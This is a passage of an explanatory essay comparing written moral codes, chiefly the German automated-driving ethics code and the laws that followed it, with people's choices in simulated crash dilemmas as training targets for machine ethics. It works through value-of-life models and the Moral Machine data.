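# Written moral rules or people's choices as training targets for machine ethics

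## What a machine could be trained on

Machine ethics is the part of AI ethics that aims to get machines to act acceptably when their decisions carry moral weight. Algorithms already make such decisions, such as which patients in an exchange scheme get which donated kidneys, as Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues noted in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Anyone who builds such a machine from a learning system has to pick a training target, which is what they train the system to reproduce or obey. One candidate is a written rule, a moral norm that a commission, legislature, company or theorist has put into words (a set of such rules is a code). Another is the simulated choice, which is what a person decides in an invented dilemma, presented in text, pictures or virtual reality, with no real victim.

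Written rules and people's choices can conflict. *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues, 2018) describes a self-driving car on a street with parked cars on one side and a sidewalk on the other. A child steps out from behind the parked cars, too close for the car to stop, and the car could swerve only onto the sidewalk, where an adult is walking. When the researchers put people in Germany at the wheel of a simulated car, with a child in one lane and an adult in the other, about 90% spared the child. But the ethics commission that the German government set up to write norms for automated driving treats weighing the victims' ages as discrimination. A car that obeyed the commission would have to decide on some ground other than age, and might therefore hit the child.

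### The trolley problem and value learning

Philosophers have argued over a relative of this case since 1967, when Philippa Foot described the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it enters. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who named the trolley problem, later gave the decision to a bystander who can divert the trolley with a lever. In another version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people approve of pulling the lever and disapprove of the push, though each sacrifices one person to save five. The trolley problem is to find a principle that explains the difference. On a utilitarian view, only consequences make an action right or wrong, so the lever and the push are either both right or both wrong. Deontological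 views put duties and rights first. Many forbid using a person merely as a means, which rules out the push but not necessarily the lever.

Counting lives cannot decide between one child and one adult, so the choice depends on who the victims are. A utilitarian could still count the years each has left, which favours the child. Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) based an experiment on comparisons like this in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*. Participants wearing a headset drove towards two obstacles, one in each lane, and chose a lane with the arrow keys. The obstacles ranged from inanimate objects through animals to people. Participants could no longer steer once they were about 15 metres from impact, so they could not escape the choice by zigzagging. Researchers call this a forced-choice dilemma, meaning that the person must pick one of two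 harms and cannot abstain or treat them as equal.

Training a machine on people's choices is a form of value learning, which means inferring from human behaviour or judgements what a machine should pursue. It is appealing because nobody has managed to write down everything people care about. One method, *inverse reinforcement learning*, starts from people's behaviour and infers a reward that would explain it, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning the designer supplies the reward and the machine searches for behaviour that earns it. Another method asks people to rate or compare a system's outputs and fits a reward to their answers. Both produce a reward that predicts what people do but doesn't explain why they do it. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which credits the phrase "value learning problem" to Soares, points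 out that rewards learned in these ways generally have no explicit link to any particular human value or principle.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) argues that people care about far more than they can show through their actions, so a machine has to predict the rest of their values from a small sample. For fatal crashes, there are almost no real actions to learn from, which is why researchers build simulators.

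For moral dilemmas, Conitzer and colleagues proposed describing each dilemma by its morally relevant features, such as the expected number of deaths or who was at fault, asking people which action is right, and training a classifier on the answers. But people judge the same dilemma differently when the wording or the order of questions changes. Conitzer and colleagues saw that their method therefore leaves open whether a system should copy those shifts to mirror human judgement or avoid them to judge coherently.

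### Rules, opinions, simulated choices and behaviour

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their actions show. This distinction does not fit the German code, which is not a report of what people profess, or the simulator results, which do not show what people really believe. There are at least four different things to distinguish.

A written rule differs from any one person's stated preference. A commission debates the wording of a rule that is supposed to bind even people who disagree with it, and its members may well have personal leanings that the text leaves out.

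An opinion given in a survey is a stated preference in the proper sense, and it depends a good deal on the question. Bergmann and colleagues cite survey work by Bonnefon and colleagues in which people wanted others to use cars that would sacrifice their passengers, but preferred that their own car save them. Asking what cars should do is different from asking which car the respondent would like to own, and neither answer has consequences for the respondent.

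Real behaviour does have consequences for the person acting. Bergmann and colleagues mention people who buy an SUV to protect themselves even though this puts others at higher risk of injury; these buyers have spent money on their preference. A swerve in a real emergency would count as behaviour too, but it is a poor source of data. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) points out that revealed preferences give reliable information only about choices people meet in real life. Hardly anyone ever has to choose between hitting a child and hitting an adult, and a driver who does has a fraction of a second to decide, so the swerve might tell us little about anything but reflexes.

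A choice made in a driving simulator falls between a survey answer and a real swerve, and I think it is closer to the survey answer. Participants act with their hands, under time pressure, in a scene that looks like a road, but they know that nobody is standing there. They also have nothing to give up, whereas a purchase shows what someone will give up for a preference. In the experiment by Bergmann and colleagues, the screen went black five metres before the collision, in keeping with ethical guidelines, and the researchers concede that a simulation probably does not capture the full moral significance of the real situation.

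People's choices in imagined situations can differ greatly from their choices when the stakes are real. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave each of 20 people £20, which they could spend over 20 trials to weaken or stop painful shocks to a stranger. The participants believed they were watching the shocks live, but the videos were recordings. They kept an average of £12.52, while another 26 people who read a description of the experiment and imagined taking part kept an average of £1.53. When the researchers asked 88 people to predict the direction of the difference, 74% expected real stakes to make participants kinder.

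That is a huge gap, but it doesn't fully apply to cars. Participants in the experiment were tempted by money for themselves. A driver choosing between two strangers gains nothing either way, so there is less reason to expect hypocrisy. I would worry much more about simulated dilemmas in which the driver's own life is at stake, because people can give a noble answer without risking anything.

*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports a closer test, in which participants had no personal stake. In a laboratory, 794 people could let two volunteers receive painful shocks or have a third volunteer shocked instead. Their answers to ordinary hypothetical dilemmas "moderately" predicted what they did, though one of the researchers, Dries Bostyn, calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*. When participants faced the same choice again, about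 a third switched, mostly to spread the pain fairly. A simulator that presents each crash in isolation would miss that motive. An earlier experiment with mice as the victims, which the Association for Psychological Science described in *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations*, found no association between people's preferred style of moral reasoning in hypothetical cases and their behaviour in the laboratory.

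Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, replaced the people on the tracks with other participants' bonus payments. His 301 participants had answered hypothetical trolley dilemmas four to five years earlier, and those answers were still statistically significant predictors of their choices. But the bonus was only one dollar, and a statistically significant predictor can be weak. *Beyond Trolleyology* calls the overall evidence on whether hypothetical judgements predict behaviour "rather mixed", and criticizes many of the studies for observing each person's judgement and behaviour only once. Such noisy measurements may make the link look weaker than it is. I think hypothetical choices give some information about what people would do, but not enough to substitute for their actual choices.

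For traffic dilemmas, virtual reality improves little on a questionnaire. *How does the method change what we measure?* compared virtual reality with text in two studies and found largely the same decisions, with minor shifts. The medium mattered much more in the footbridge dilemma. Sütfeld and colleagues cite an experiment by Francis and colleagues in which about 10% of participants endorsed pushing a man off a bridge when they read about it, and up to 70% pushed him in virtual reality. This may be because pushing a man off a bridge is a less ordinary act than changing lanes.

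Simulated choices can still be useful as a training target. Few people would want a car to copy a panicking driver, or a machine to copy a participant who keeps the money while a stranger gets the shocks. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* questions whether revealed preferences have any authority over what a machine ought to do. However, simulated choices are evidence of moral intuitions, the moral judgements that come to people without conscious reasoning, rather than of how people behave when lives depend on it.

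### Top-down, bottom-up and mixed design

People who build moral machines also distinguish between top-down design, in which engineers install ethical principles directly in the machine, and bottom-up design, in which the machine learns from experience. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, give the example of a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. They remark that it might have learned to jostle if it had been trained on a crowded New York street. Mixed designs combine the two approaches, for instance by imposing rules as limits on what the machine may learn from observation. These labels describe how the ethics gets into the machine, while the training target is the standard its builders hold it to. A bottom-up design can therefore have a written rule as its target, as when engineers show a learning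 system thousands of examples and reward it only for obeying the rule.

### From choices to scores

To train a machine on simulated choices, someone has to turn a pile of left-or-right decisions into something that covers new cases. The usual tool is a logistic choice model. It gives each kind of potential victim a value-of-life score, and only the differences between scores matter. If *a* is the score of A and *b* the score of B, then

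P(spare A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*)))

where exp is the exponential function. With equal scores the difference is zero, exp(0) is 1, and the probability is one half. As A's score pulls ahead the probability climbs towards 1 without reaching it. A fitting procedure adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities match the observed choices as well as they can.

In the slower of two versions of their experiment, which gave participants four seconds to decide, Sütfeld and colleagues obtained a score of 2.76 for a boy and 2.12 for a man. The difference is 0.64, exp(−0.64) is about 0.527, and 1/1.527 is about 0.655. So the model predicts that drivers spare the boy roughly 65% of the time. (The full model also has terms for the lane in which the car starts and for any general preference for left or right, which the formula above leaves out.)

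The single score is a strong simplification that, among other things, rules out circular preferences. A rival model with a separate number for each of the 153 possible pairings allows them, and when fitted to these data it ranked a goat above a boar, the boar above a deer and the deer above the goat. But the single-score model was slightly better at predicting choices not used to fit it, at 91.6% against 89.3%, because the rival had so many numbers to fit that it partly fitted noise.

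The 65% is also a prediction based on all the trials together, not a count of drivers who had to choose between a boy and a man. The same model gave a 41.8% chance that drivers would sacrifice a man rather than a woman, but in the direct comparisons they sacrificed the man four times out of five. Five trials prove very little, but they show that the model's prediction can differ from the result of a direct comparison. The 65% also differs from the roughly 90% who spared the child when Bergmann and colleagues tested that pairing directly.

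Suppose the 65% were exactly right. A car trained to reproduce people's choices in proportion would hit the boy about one time in three, while a car trained on the same choices to always protect whoever had the higher score would never hit him. An engineer could not decide which car to build from the choices alone.

Positions on what to train a machine on fall into four groups. Some people would use written rules, some would use people's choices in dilemmas, and some would combine the two so that each corrects or limits the other. The fourth group would stop using crash dilemmas, and the codes written for them, as a basis for machine ethics. The groups disagree about whether such dilemmas resemble anything a machine will really face, how often rules and choices conflict, and how much of that conflict is due to error. The hardest question is whether a rule should still take priority over an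 intuition that is widely shared and not mistaken.

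## The case for written rules

People who want machines to obey written rules care about having reasons that anyone can accept or dispute. A ministry could publish a table of value-of-life scores as easily as a rule, but the scores only summarize what participants chose and give no such reasons. A commission has to defend a rule before publishing it, a parliament can amend it, and an inspector can check whether a car obeys it. The same rule also binds every manufacturer, while a target fitted to choices depends on whose choices the engineers happened to collect.

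Written rules can also protect people whom a majority would disfavour. In the Technical University of Munich's interview *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist who helped to write the German code, rejects an instruction to "hit the man with the walking frame" because human dignity is inviolable. His interviewer suggests that most drivers would do just that. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, think that a majority's moral judgement should normally carry weight. But even they make an exception for votes that pit a majority against a minority that can be identified in advance, such as a vote between the old and the young. They add that a constitutional democracy can turn popular preferences into law only within the limits of fundamental rights.

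Programming a car in advance also removes an excuse that drivers have. German criminal lawyers discuss an ancient case in which two shipwrecked sailors reach for a plank that can carry only one, and one pushes the other off. As Paulo and colleagues explain, the killing is illegal in German law but goes unpunished, because the law would otherwise require the survivor to drown. A driver who swerves in panic might hope for similar leniency, but a programmer who makes the same decision months earlier and in no danger has little claim to it. Supporters of written rules conclude that such a decision should be general and public.

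### The German commission

Alexander Dobrindt, then head of Germany's transport ministry (BMVI), appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving in July 2016. He and its chairman presented the final report on 20 June 2017, according to *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017), an announcement by acatech, the German academy of engineering. Lütge's *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) notes that few countries, if any, had produced a broad ethics code for such cars before regulating them.

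The chairman, Udo Di Fabio, is a law professor and former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. The commission's report, BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), lists 13 other members, and only one of the 14 was a woman. The 13 included a professor of criminal law, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, a former federal public prosecutor, and the heads of the consumer federation and of the ADAC, the national automobile club. A Daimler board member and Volkswagen's head of research and development represented the car industry.

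The members divided into five working groups. The criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf led the group on unavoidable harm. The full commission met five times in Berlin and went on test drives. In January 2017 it heard outside experts, including the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, who spoke on dilemmas.

The commission did not give citizens a chance to state their preferences. Jean-François Bonnefon, who has surveyed the public on crash dilemmas, sees nothing wrong with trusting well-informed specialists, but he regrets this omission, especially because the specialists disagreed. Paulo and colleagues, who quote him, also cite research that found no sign that philosophical expertise makes moral judgements less sensitive to how questions are worded and ordered. If that is right, the commission's authority must come from its procedure rather than from its members having better intuitions than other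 people. People with different interests argued for ten months and then had to put their reasons in writing.

### What the code requires

Most of the 20 rules cover matters such as licensing, liability, data and the handover of control between car and driver, rather than the choice of victims. Rule 2 makes approval depend on cars causing less harm than human drivers. Under Rule 5, engineers should prevent dilemmas from arising, for instance by restricting cars to roads they can handle or by improving their brakes. The rules for unavoidable crashes apply when prevention fails.

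Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. Rule 9 contains four norms:

- It prohibits any distinction by personal features, and gives age, gender, and physical or mental constitution as examples.
- It prohibits offsetting victims against one another.
- It adds that "General programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable."
- It forbids people who take part in creating the risks of traffic to sacrifice people who do not.

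The ban on offsetting and the permission to reduce injuries look contradictory, since a program that reduces injuries will sometimes steer towards one person to avoid two. The commission tries to reconcile them by looking at what the programmer knows. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected a law that would have let the state shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state would be treating the innocent people on board as mere instruments. Those people are identifiable when someone gives the order, whereas a programmer writing a general instruction does not know who will later be in which lane. According to the BMVI report, if the instruction lowers every road user's risk equally, it was in the interest even of the person it eventually kills. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

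This argument depends on how likely each person is to be in each position. Suppose a car has to hit either a pair of pedestrians or a single pedestrian, and that three people are equally likely to be in any of the three positions. If the car chooses a side at random, each person has a 1/2 chance of dying. If it always hits the single pedestrian, each has a 1/3 chance, so everyone's risk falls by the same amount. But suppose one woman usually walks alone, and is the single pedestrian in six such crashes out of ten. Always hitting the single pedestrian then raises her risk from 1/2 to 6/10, which violates the commission's condition. The commission's report offers no way to check whether the condition holds on real roads. A program that favours the young violates it more obviously, because the programmer knows in advance that it raises the risk for everyone who is already old.

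The commission refused to infer that a car may sacrifice one person to save several in an emergency, and it classed every killing by an automated vehicle as a wrong. It added that matters might be different when several lives are already in immediate danger, where it seemed reasonable to require the course that kills the fewest people. The members could not agree on this point and asked for further studies. Lütge is more definite in his interview and reports the conclusion that one can justify reducing the number of casualties.

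Calling every such death a wrong does not make the manufacturer liable for it. The report compares these deaths to one caused by an airbag that inflates improperly. That death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything one could reasonably expect to reduce the risk.

The report's example for passengers is a car on a hillside road with children playing ahead and a cliff at the side. A human driver could choose to go over the cliff. If a programmer makes that choice, someone else has decided that the driver should die, even if the decision is morally correct. The commission therefore refused to require passengers to sacrifice themselves. Lütge thinks the car can then only brake as hard as possible. But passengers take part in the risks of traffic, so the car may not save them at the expense of people who do not. The report never defines who those people are, and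 it is unclear whether children playing on the road would count.

In Rule 8, the commission expressed doubt about writing such rules at all. It held that a genuine choice between one life and another depends on the particular situation, so nobody can standardize such choices or program them in a way that is "ethically unquestionable". A programmer has to decide without knowing the circumstances, which a court can take into account when it judges a driver afterwards.

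### What became law

The German parliament adopted part of the code in the autonomous driving act, which took effect on 28 July 2021 according to Luther's *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving*, a law firm's briefing. The act added new sections to the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), the road traffic act, whose current text the Bundesministerium der Justiz (the federal justice ministry) publishes. In the version of May 2026, section 1e requires an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

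- Its design must aim at avoiding and reducing harm.
- If it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority.
- If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it must apply, in translation, "no further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics".

The ban on weighing age is now a condition for operating a driverless car in Germany. The act neither repeats the ban on offsetting victims nor requires a car to save the greater number of people.

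A more detailed ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung*, followed in 2022. The car must detect people, animals and objects, predict what they will do, weigh the risks, and manoeuvre accordingly. It must avoid a collision if it can do so by emergency braking or by a swerve that endangers no one. If it can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's, it must not put its occupants first. Lawyers call this the "Mercedes rule", after a Mercedes representative who said the company's cars would do so.

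German law also provides for the inspection that supporters of written rules want. Under the road traffic act, the manufacturer must give a binding declaration that the car meets the requirements, and the owner must store data on accidents, near-accidents and unplanned swerves. Under the ordinance, manufacturers must give the Federal Motor Transport Authority access to software and algorithms on request. The authority must withdraw its approval if the cars no longer comply.

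The European Union has since adopted similar wording. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated driving systems, forbids weighting people by personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable. It also forbids ranking the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of people inside. When the German government sent its bill to the Bundestag in 2021, it promised to adapt the act once adequate European rules existed. The German act now accepts an approval under the EU regulation in place of a national one, although a German authority still has to approve the area where the car will drive. *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (February 2026), a position paper from the digital industry association Bitkom, called for EU-wide approval of operation and operating areas as well.

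Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles, with the aim that automated vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act has no clause on weighing lives. Because its standard covers overall driving safety, it could leave the choice between victims to the manufacturer unless the principles address it. In 2025 the government set the second half of 2027 as its target for putting the full system into operation. UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping requires a system to avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another, but does not rank potential victims.

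### From a code to a program

A computer cannot act directly on a rule such as "Human life has the highest priority", but engineers can translate a code of such rules into ordered constraints, followed by an objective that chooses among the remaining options. The car's planning software lists the physically possible manoeuvres, such as braking in lane or braking while steering left, and predicts the consequences of each. It discards the manoeuvres that violate the highest constraint, then applies the next constraint to the rest. If every manoeuvre violates a constraint, as often happens in a dilemma, the software keeps those that violate it least.

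One possible version of the German code would give each manoeuvre *m* four numbers:

(*U*(*m*), *H*(*m*), *A*(*m*), *D*(*m*))

Here *U* is the expected harm to people who take no part in creating the risk, *H* the expected harm to other people, *A* the harm to animals and *D* the damage to property. The software compares manoeuvres on *U* first and uses the next number only to break a tie. Under this ordering, property damage can never outweigh an injured person, whereas in a weighted sum enough of it eventually would.

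The ordering can be too strict. Estimated risks almost never tie exactly, so the car would wreck a lorry to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of bruising someone. Engineers can set a tolerance and treat small differences as ties, but comparing manoeuvres in pairs may then produce no winner. Suppose the tolerance is one percentage point and three manoeuvres have injury risks of 0%, 0.6% and 1.2%, with the safer ones causing more property damage. The second beats the first on damage, the third beats the second on damage, and the first beats the third on injury. The software can avoid this cycle by keeping every manoeuvre within one point of the safest and then picking the least damaging, which is the second. But neither the code nor the German act sets a tolerance, so someone at the manufacturer has to choose one.

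The commission knew its ranking was crude. The BMVI report notes that damage to property might mean an oil spill from a tanker or the collapse of a city's power grid, and either could injure people later. The commission adopted the ranking anyway because engineers could implement it and it seemed likely to reduce accidents in most cases.

The ban on personal features, by contrast, restricts the information the car may use. An inspector can test it without understanding the software by running the same simulated crash twice, once with an adult and once with a child in the same position and moving the same way, and checking whether the car steers differently. A complete ban on detecting age would be a mistake, though, because the car has to predict how people will move, and a child may run where an adult would stop. Engineers could let the car use age to predict movement but not to compare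 harms.

Injuries are harder to deal with. A frail person may die from an impact that a healthy adult would survive, so a car that estimates harm accurately will tend to steer away from the frail person. Rule 9 prohibits distinctions by physical constitution. If that covers injury estimates, engineers would have to assume an average body for everyone and accept that some estimates will be wrong. Neither the code nor the act specifies whether it does.

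Engineers can penalize a learning system's violations during training, or pass its output through a separate filter that blocks forbidden manoeuvres. Penalties make violations rarer, while a filter can prevent them entirely as long as the car perceives the scene correctly. The commission distinguished systems that learn only during development from those that keep learning on the road. Rule 18 forbids systems that keep learning if they undermine the other rules, and the commission wanted to keep them out of safety-critical functions until they had proved reliable. The ordinance also requires new approval for changes made to a car after its initial approval, which makes it difficult for a car to learn to depart from its written rules.

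### Four crashes under the German rules

Two people are in the car's lane and one is in the next lane, and the car cannot stop in time. The program sketched above would steer towards the one. The commission's permission for general programming supports this, but its refusal to sacrifice one person for several counts against it, because the single person was safe until the car swerved. The case for swerving is stronger if the car is skidding and all three are already in danger, but the commission failed to agree on that situation. The road traffic act probably allows a program to count victims, since their number is not a personal characteristic of any of them, but does not require it. The ordinance requires a swerve only if it endangers nobody. Two manufacturers could therefore program opposite responses and perhaps both comply with the law.

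The code gives a fairly clear answer when a car must hit either two people on the road or one on the pavement. If the pedestrian on the pavement takes no part in creating the risk, the car must not drive into him to save the others. It should brake in its lane, even if two people die instead of one. Ordinary traffic law supports the same answer, because it requires cars to keep off the pavement. The answer would be less clear if the two people on the road were also pedestrians who took no part in creating the risk, as they might be on a zebra crossing.

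If the car must hit either a child on the road or an adult on the pavement, the rule about the pavement applies again and the car would stay in its lane, though most people in the simulator spared the child. If both are on the road, the rules prohibit using age and give no other basis for choosing. The car could brake in its lane, choose at random, or steer to where it would hit more slowly. Lütge's advice for the cliff case, to brake as effectively as possible, would work as a default here and has the advantage that nobody selects a victim, but engineers would have to add it.

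Suppose a car can either steer left, which gives a cyclist a 90% chance of a broken wrist, or brake straight ahead, which gives a pedestrian a 1% chance of dying. Steering left has the lower expected harm if a death is more than 90 times as bad as a broken wrist (0.9 / 0.01). Many people would accept that. But if the pedestrian's risk of death is one in a million, a death would have to be more than 900,000 times as bad. Under a strict ranking of death above injury, the car would still steer left.

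The commission preferred injuries to deaths and fewer victims to more, but it did not say how to weigh the severity of harm against its probability. Lütge comes closest when he says that a car should graze several people rather than kill one, but he assumes that the outcomes are certain. The ordinance requires the car to weigh risks but does not specify the weights.

### Gaps left on purpose

Critics can fairly object that the code clearly forbids some grounds for choosing a victim but doesn't tell programmers what they also need to know: how much numbers count and how to compare different risks. The rule-makers can reply that they left these questions open deliberately. The commission argued in Rule 8 that general rules cannot settle dilemmas, and it recorded its members' disagreement instead of hiding it in a compromise. A rule adopted without agreement would also have fixed an answer before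 anyone had experience with the cars. Legislatures often leave such questions to courts and regulators, and parliament may well have deliberately stayed silent on numbers too, four years after the commission had failed to agree.

Gaps in written rules are less of a problem in laws that people apply, because a judge can wait until a case arises and then hear both sides. A self-driving car that meets a gap has to act at once, and its action depends on a tolerance or weight that an engineer chose earlier. If nobody else fills the gap, the manufacturer does, without the public argument that was the main reason to favor written rules.

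As a remedy, the commission proposed a public agency to collect the lessons of accidents, a neutral body to keep a catalogue of difficult scenarios from which common standards could develop, and public guidance on programming, which an independent body would review. Lütge also wants the neutral body to test the technology before it goes on sale. German law has adopted only some of this. Under the ordinance, the manufacturer submits a catalogue of test scenarios with its application, and the authority can demand to see the algorithms. This lets the regulator find out how a company has filled the gaps, but gives the public no way to do so.

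## The case for people's choices in dilemmas

A written code can rank people above animals without specifying how much risk to a person is acceptable to save an animal. Suppose a car must either almost certainly kill a dog or take a 5% risk of injuring a person. Under a strict ranking, it hits the dog, however small the risk to the person. Anyone who finds that excessive has to put a number on the acceptable risk. Supporters of training machines on simulated choices think people's own decisions can supply such numbers.

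Sütfeld and colleagues raised the dog example in their driving-simulator study. *Response* (Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues, 2018) adds that real crashes almost never match a textbook case. Many factors matter to some degree and with some probability, so a set of yes-or-no rules will miss some combinations, draw arbitrary boundaries, or grow too large for anyone to understand. A fitted model gives each factor a weight and can compare any two crashes described by those factors.

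Sütfeld and colleagues also argue that moral intuitions change with the situation. People are less willing to sacrifice one person for several when the dilemma is more personal or the victim is emotionally closer to them. The researchers conclude that there is "no ground truth in our ethical intuitions that holds irrespective of context", and that a machine for a particular setting should be based on decisions people make in that setting. For a car, the setting is a road seen from the driver's position, with a few seconds to decide. They admit that nobody has a complete theory of how people form moral judgements, but hope that a simple model can predict choices well if it covers only a narrow range of situations.

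A further argument is that people will accept machines that share their judgements. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, argue that even if ethicists agreed on how cars should resolve dilemmas, their work would be useless if citizens disagreed and refused to switch to the cars. They also predict a strong backlash on the day a car sacrifices children. Both claims are plausible, but the paper tests neither. In surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, people wanted others to use cars that they did not want for themselves, so a manufacturer that matched its customers' moral judgements might lose those customers. The risk of a backlash is a reason to find out what the public thinks, but a government could respond by explaining an unpopular rule instead of dropping it. Awad and colleagues themselves do not think policymakers must follow public opinion.

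### Three models of the same drivers

Sütfeld and colleagues recruited 105 people, 76 men and 29 women, with an average age of 31. Most were university students or visitors to a philosophy conference. The study used 17 different obstacles, some of them groups, plus an empty lane as a control, for 153 possible pairings. Each participant faced nine pairings with four seconds to decide and nine with one second. The researchers kept the sessions short because long ones in virtual reality can cause nausea. They pooled all the answers.

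The researchers excluded one participant who had partly misunderstood the task and three whose decisions contradicted the model's predictions more than half the time. That left 101 people and 909 trials at each speed, or about six trials per pairing. Excluding people because they disagree with a model makes the model look more accurate. The three would have added 27 trials at each speed, so the effect on accuracy is at most about three percentage points. However, they may have had the most unusual moral views.

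The researchers fitted three logistic models to the remaining choices:

- The pairing model has a separate number for each of the 153 pairings.
- The obstacle model has one value-of-life score for each of the 17 obstacles and the empty lane.
- The cluster model has only five scores, for the empty lane, objects, animals, single humans, and groups.

Each model also has two numbers for lanes, one for a general preference for left or right and one for the lane the car starts in. This brings the totals to 155, 20 and 7.

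To measure accuracy, the researchers divided the trials into ten parts, fitted each model to nine of them and predicted the tenth, and repeated this until they had predicted every part. They also calculated the Bayesian Information Criterion, or BIC, which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalizes it for each number it has to fit:

BIC = *k* ln(*n*) − 2 ln(*L*)

Here *k* is the number of fitted parameters, *n* is the number of trials, and *L* is the probability that the fitted model gives to people's actual choices. A lower BIC is better. With 909 trials, ln(*n*) is about 6.81, so an extra parameter has to reduce the second term, the misfit, by more than 6.81 to lower the BIC. The table gives the results when people had four seconds to decide. The penalty and misfit are calculated from the published BIC values and the formula.

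| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Penalty | Misfit | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing | 155 | 89.3% | 1,055.9 | 293.2 | 1,349.1 |
| Obstacle | 20 | 91.6% | 136.2 | 420.6 | 556.8 |
| Cluster | 7 | 91.2% | 47.7 | 449.5 | 497.2 |

The pairing model fits the choices best, but BIC penalizes it very heavily for its 155 parameters, and it predicts new choices slightly worse than the other models do. The obstacle model is 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the cluster model, or about four trials out of 909. The obstacle model's 13 additional parameters reduce the misfit by 29 but increase the penalty by 89, so the cluster model has the better BIC.

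This result is awkward for anyone who wants a car to learn whom to spare, because the cluster model gives a boy and a man the same score. The researchers rejected their hypothesis that distinctions within a category would improve the predictions, but they still thought that age would matter in a larger data set. The experiment had too few trials per pairing to show much about choices between two humans.

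The high accuracy is also weak evidence about such choices. Many of the pairings set a person against an animal or an object, and it is easy to predict that drivers will spare the person. When both obstacles belong to the same category, the cluster model can use only the lanes to predict the choice. Removing its two lane terms reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 86.4%, mainly because drivers with four seconds to decide were reluctant to change lanes.

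The researchers call this reluctance to change lanes small, but it is large compared with the difference between the scores for a boy and a man, which is 0.64. The lane coefficient was 0.47 in size, so a driver facing two equally scored victims would stay in lane about 62% of the time. Combining these numbers gives only a rough estimate, because they come from different models, but it suggests that drivers would spare the boy about 75% of the time if the man were in their lane and about 54% of the time if the boy were. Some moral philosophers would defend this difference because they think steering into someone is worse than failing to steer away, while others would call it a bias. An engineer can delete the lane term, but people's choices alone don't justify deleting it while keeping the term for age.

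### What a single score hides

A model with one score per obstacle cannot represent the pairing model's circular ranking of goat, boar and deer, but that ranking may well be due to chance. If drivers valued the three animals equally and chose at random, each of the three comparisons could favor either animal. Ignoring ties, two of the eight possible outcomes are circular, so a circular ranking would appear a quarter of the time.

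Drivers sacrificed the man in four of the five direct comparisons between a man and a woman, although his score was higher (2.12 against 1.79). Even if the true rate were the predicted 41.8%, drivers would sacrifice the man in at least four of five comparisons about one time in ten. With one second to decide, drivers spared the man in four cases out of seven. But Sütfeld and colleagues cite a virtual-reality trolley experiment by Skulmowski and colleagues in which participants sacrificed the man about 58% of the time. Sütfeld and colleagues suggest that people who have time to think may spare the woman because it seems socially desirable.

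If so, the score misses a real preference. The man's score depends on all his pairings, most of which are against animals, objects or groups. People could spare men and women equally often in those trials and still favour the woman when the choice is between the two. Five trials are too few to settle this, but a much larger data set shows the same kind of failure.

### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is a website that Awad and colleagues opened in June 2016 to find out how people want self-driving cars to behave in unavoidable accidents. By December 2017 it had collected 39.6 million decisions in ten languages from about 2.3 million people. In each dilemma, a driverless car's brakes fail and it must either stay on course or swerve. Users see a picture of each outcome and click on the one they prefer. Each side of the dilemma has one to five characters, drawn from 20 that include a baby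 in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a homeless person, a criminal, doctors, athletes, a dog and a cat.

A session has 13 dilemmas. Twelve are about six factors, with two dilemmas for each: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The last is completely random. In every dilemma, the website also varies which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Together, these variations allow about 26 million different dilemmas, not counting the completely random ones.

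To estimate the effect of age, the researchers took dilemmas with younger characters on one side and older ones on the other. They subtracted the rate at which users spared the older side from the rate at which they spared the younger side, and the difference was 0.49. Since users had to spare one side, the two rates should add up to 1, so users spared the younger side about 74.5% of the time. The subtraction isolates age because the website assigned the other circumstances at random, so young characters were no more likely than old ones to be in the car's path or to be crossing on a red light.

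Some comparisons needed corrections. Passengers cannot jaywalk, for example, so Awad and colleagues compared passengers with pedestrians only in dilemmas without crossing signals. They also gave more weight to answers to the kinds of dilemma the website showed less often.

An effect of 0.49 would arise if everyone spared the younger side three times out of four, but also if three-quarters of users always did so and a quarter never did. The size of the effect also depends on which dilemmas the researchers include. The main analysis excluded a small set of dilemmas between similar groups, in which users could not favour the young. Awad and colleagues expect that including these dilemmas and giving them equal representation would halve the effects of age, gender, fitness, status and species.

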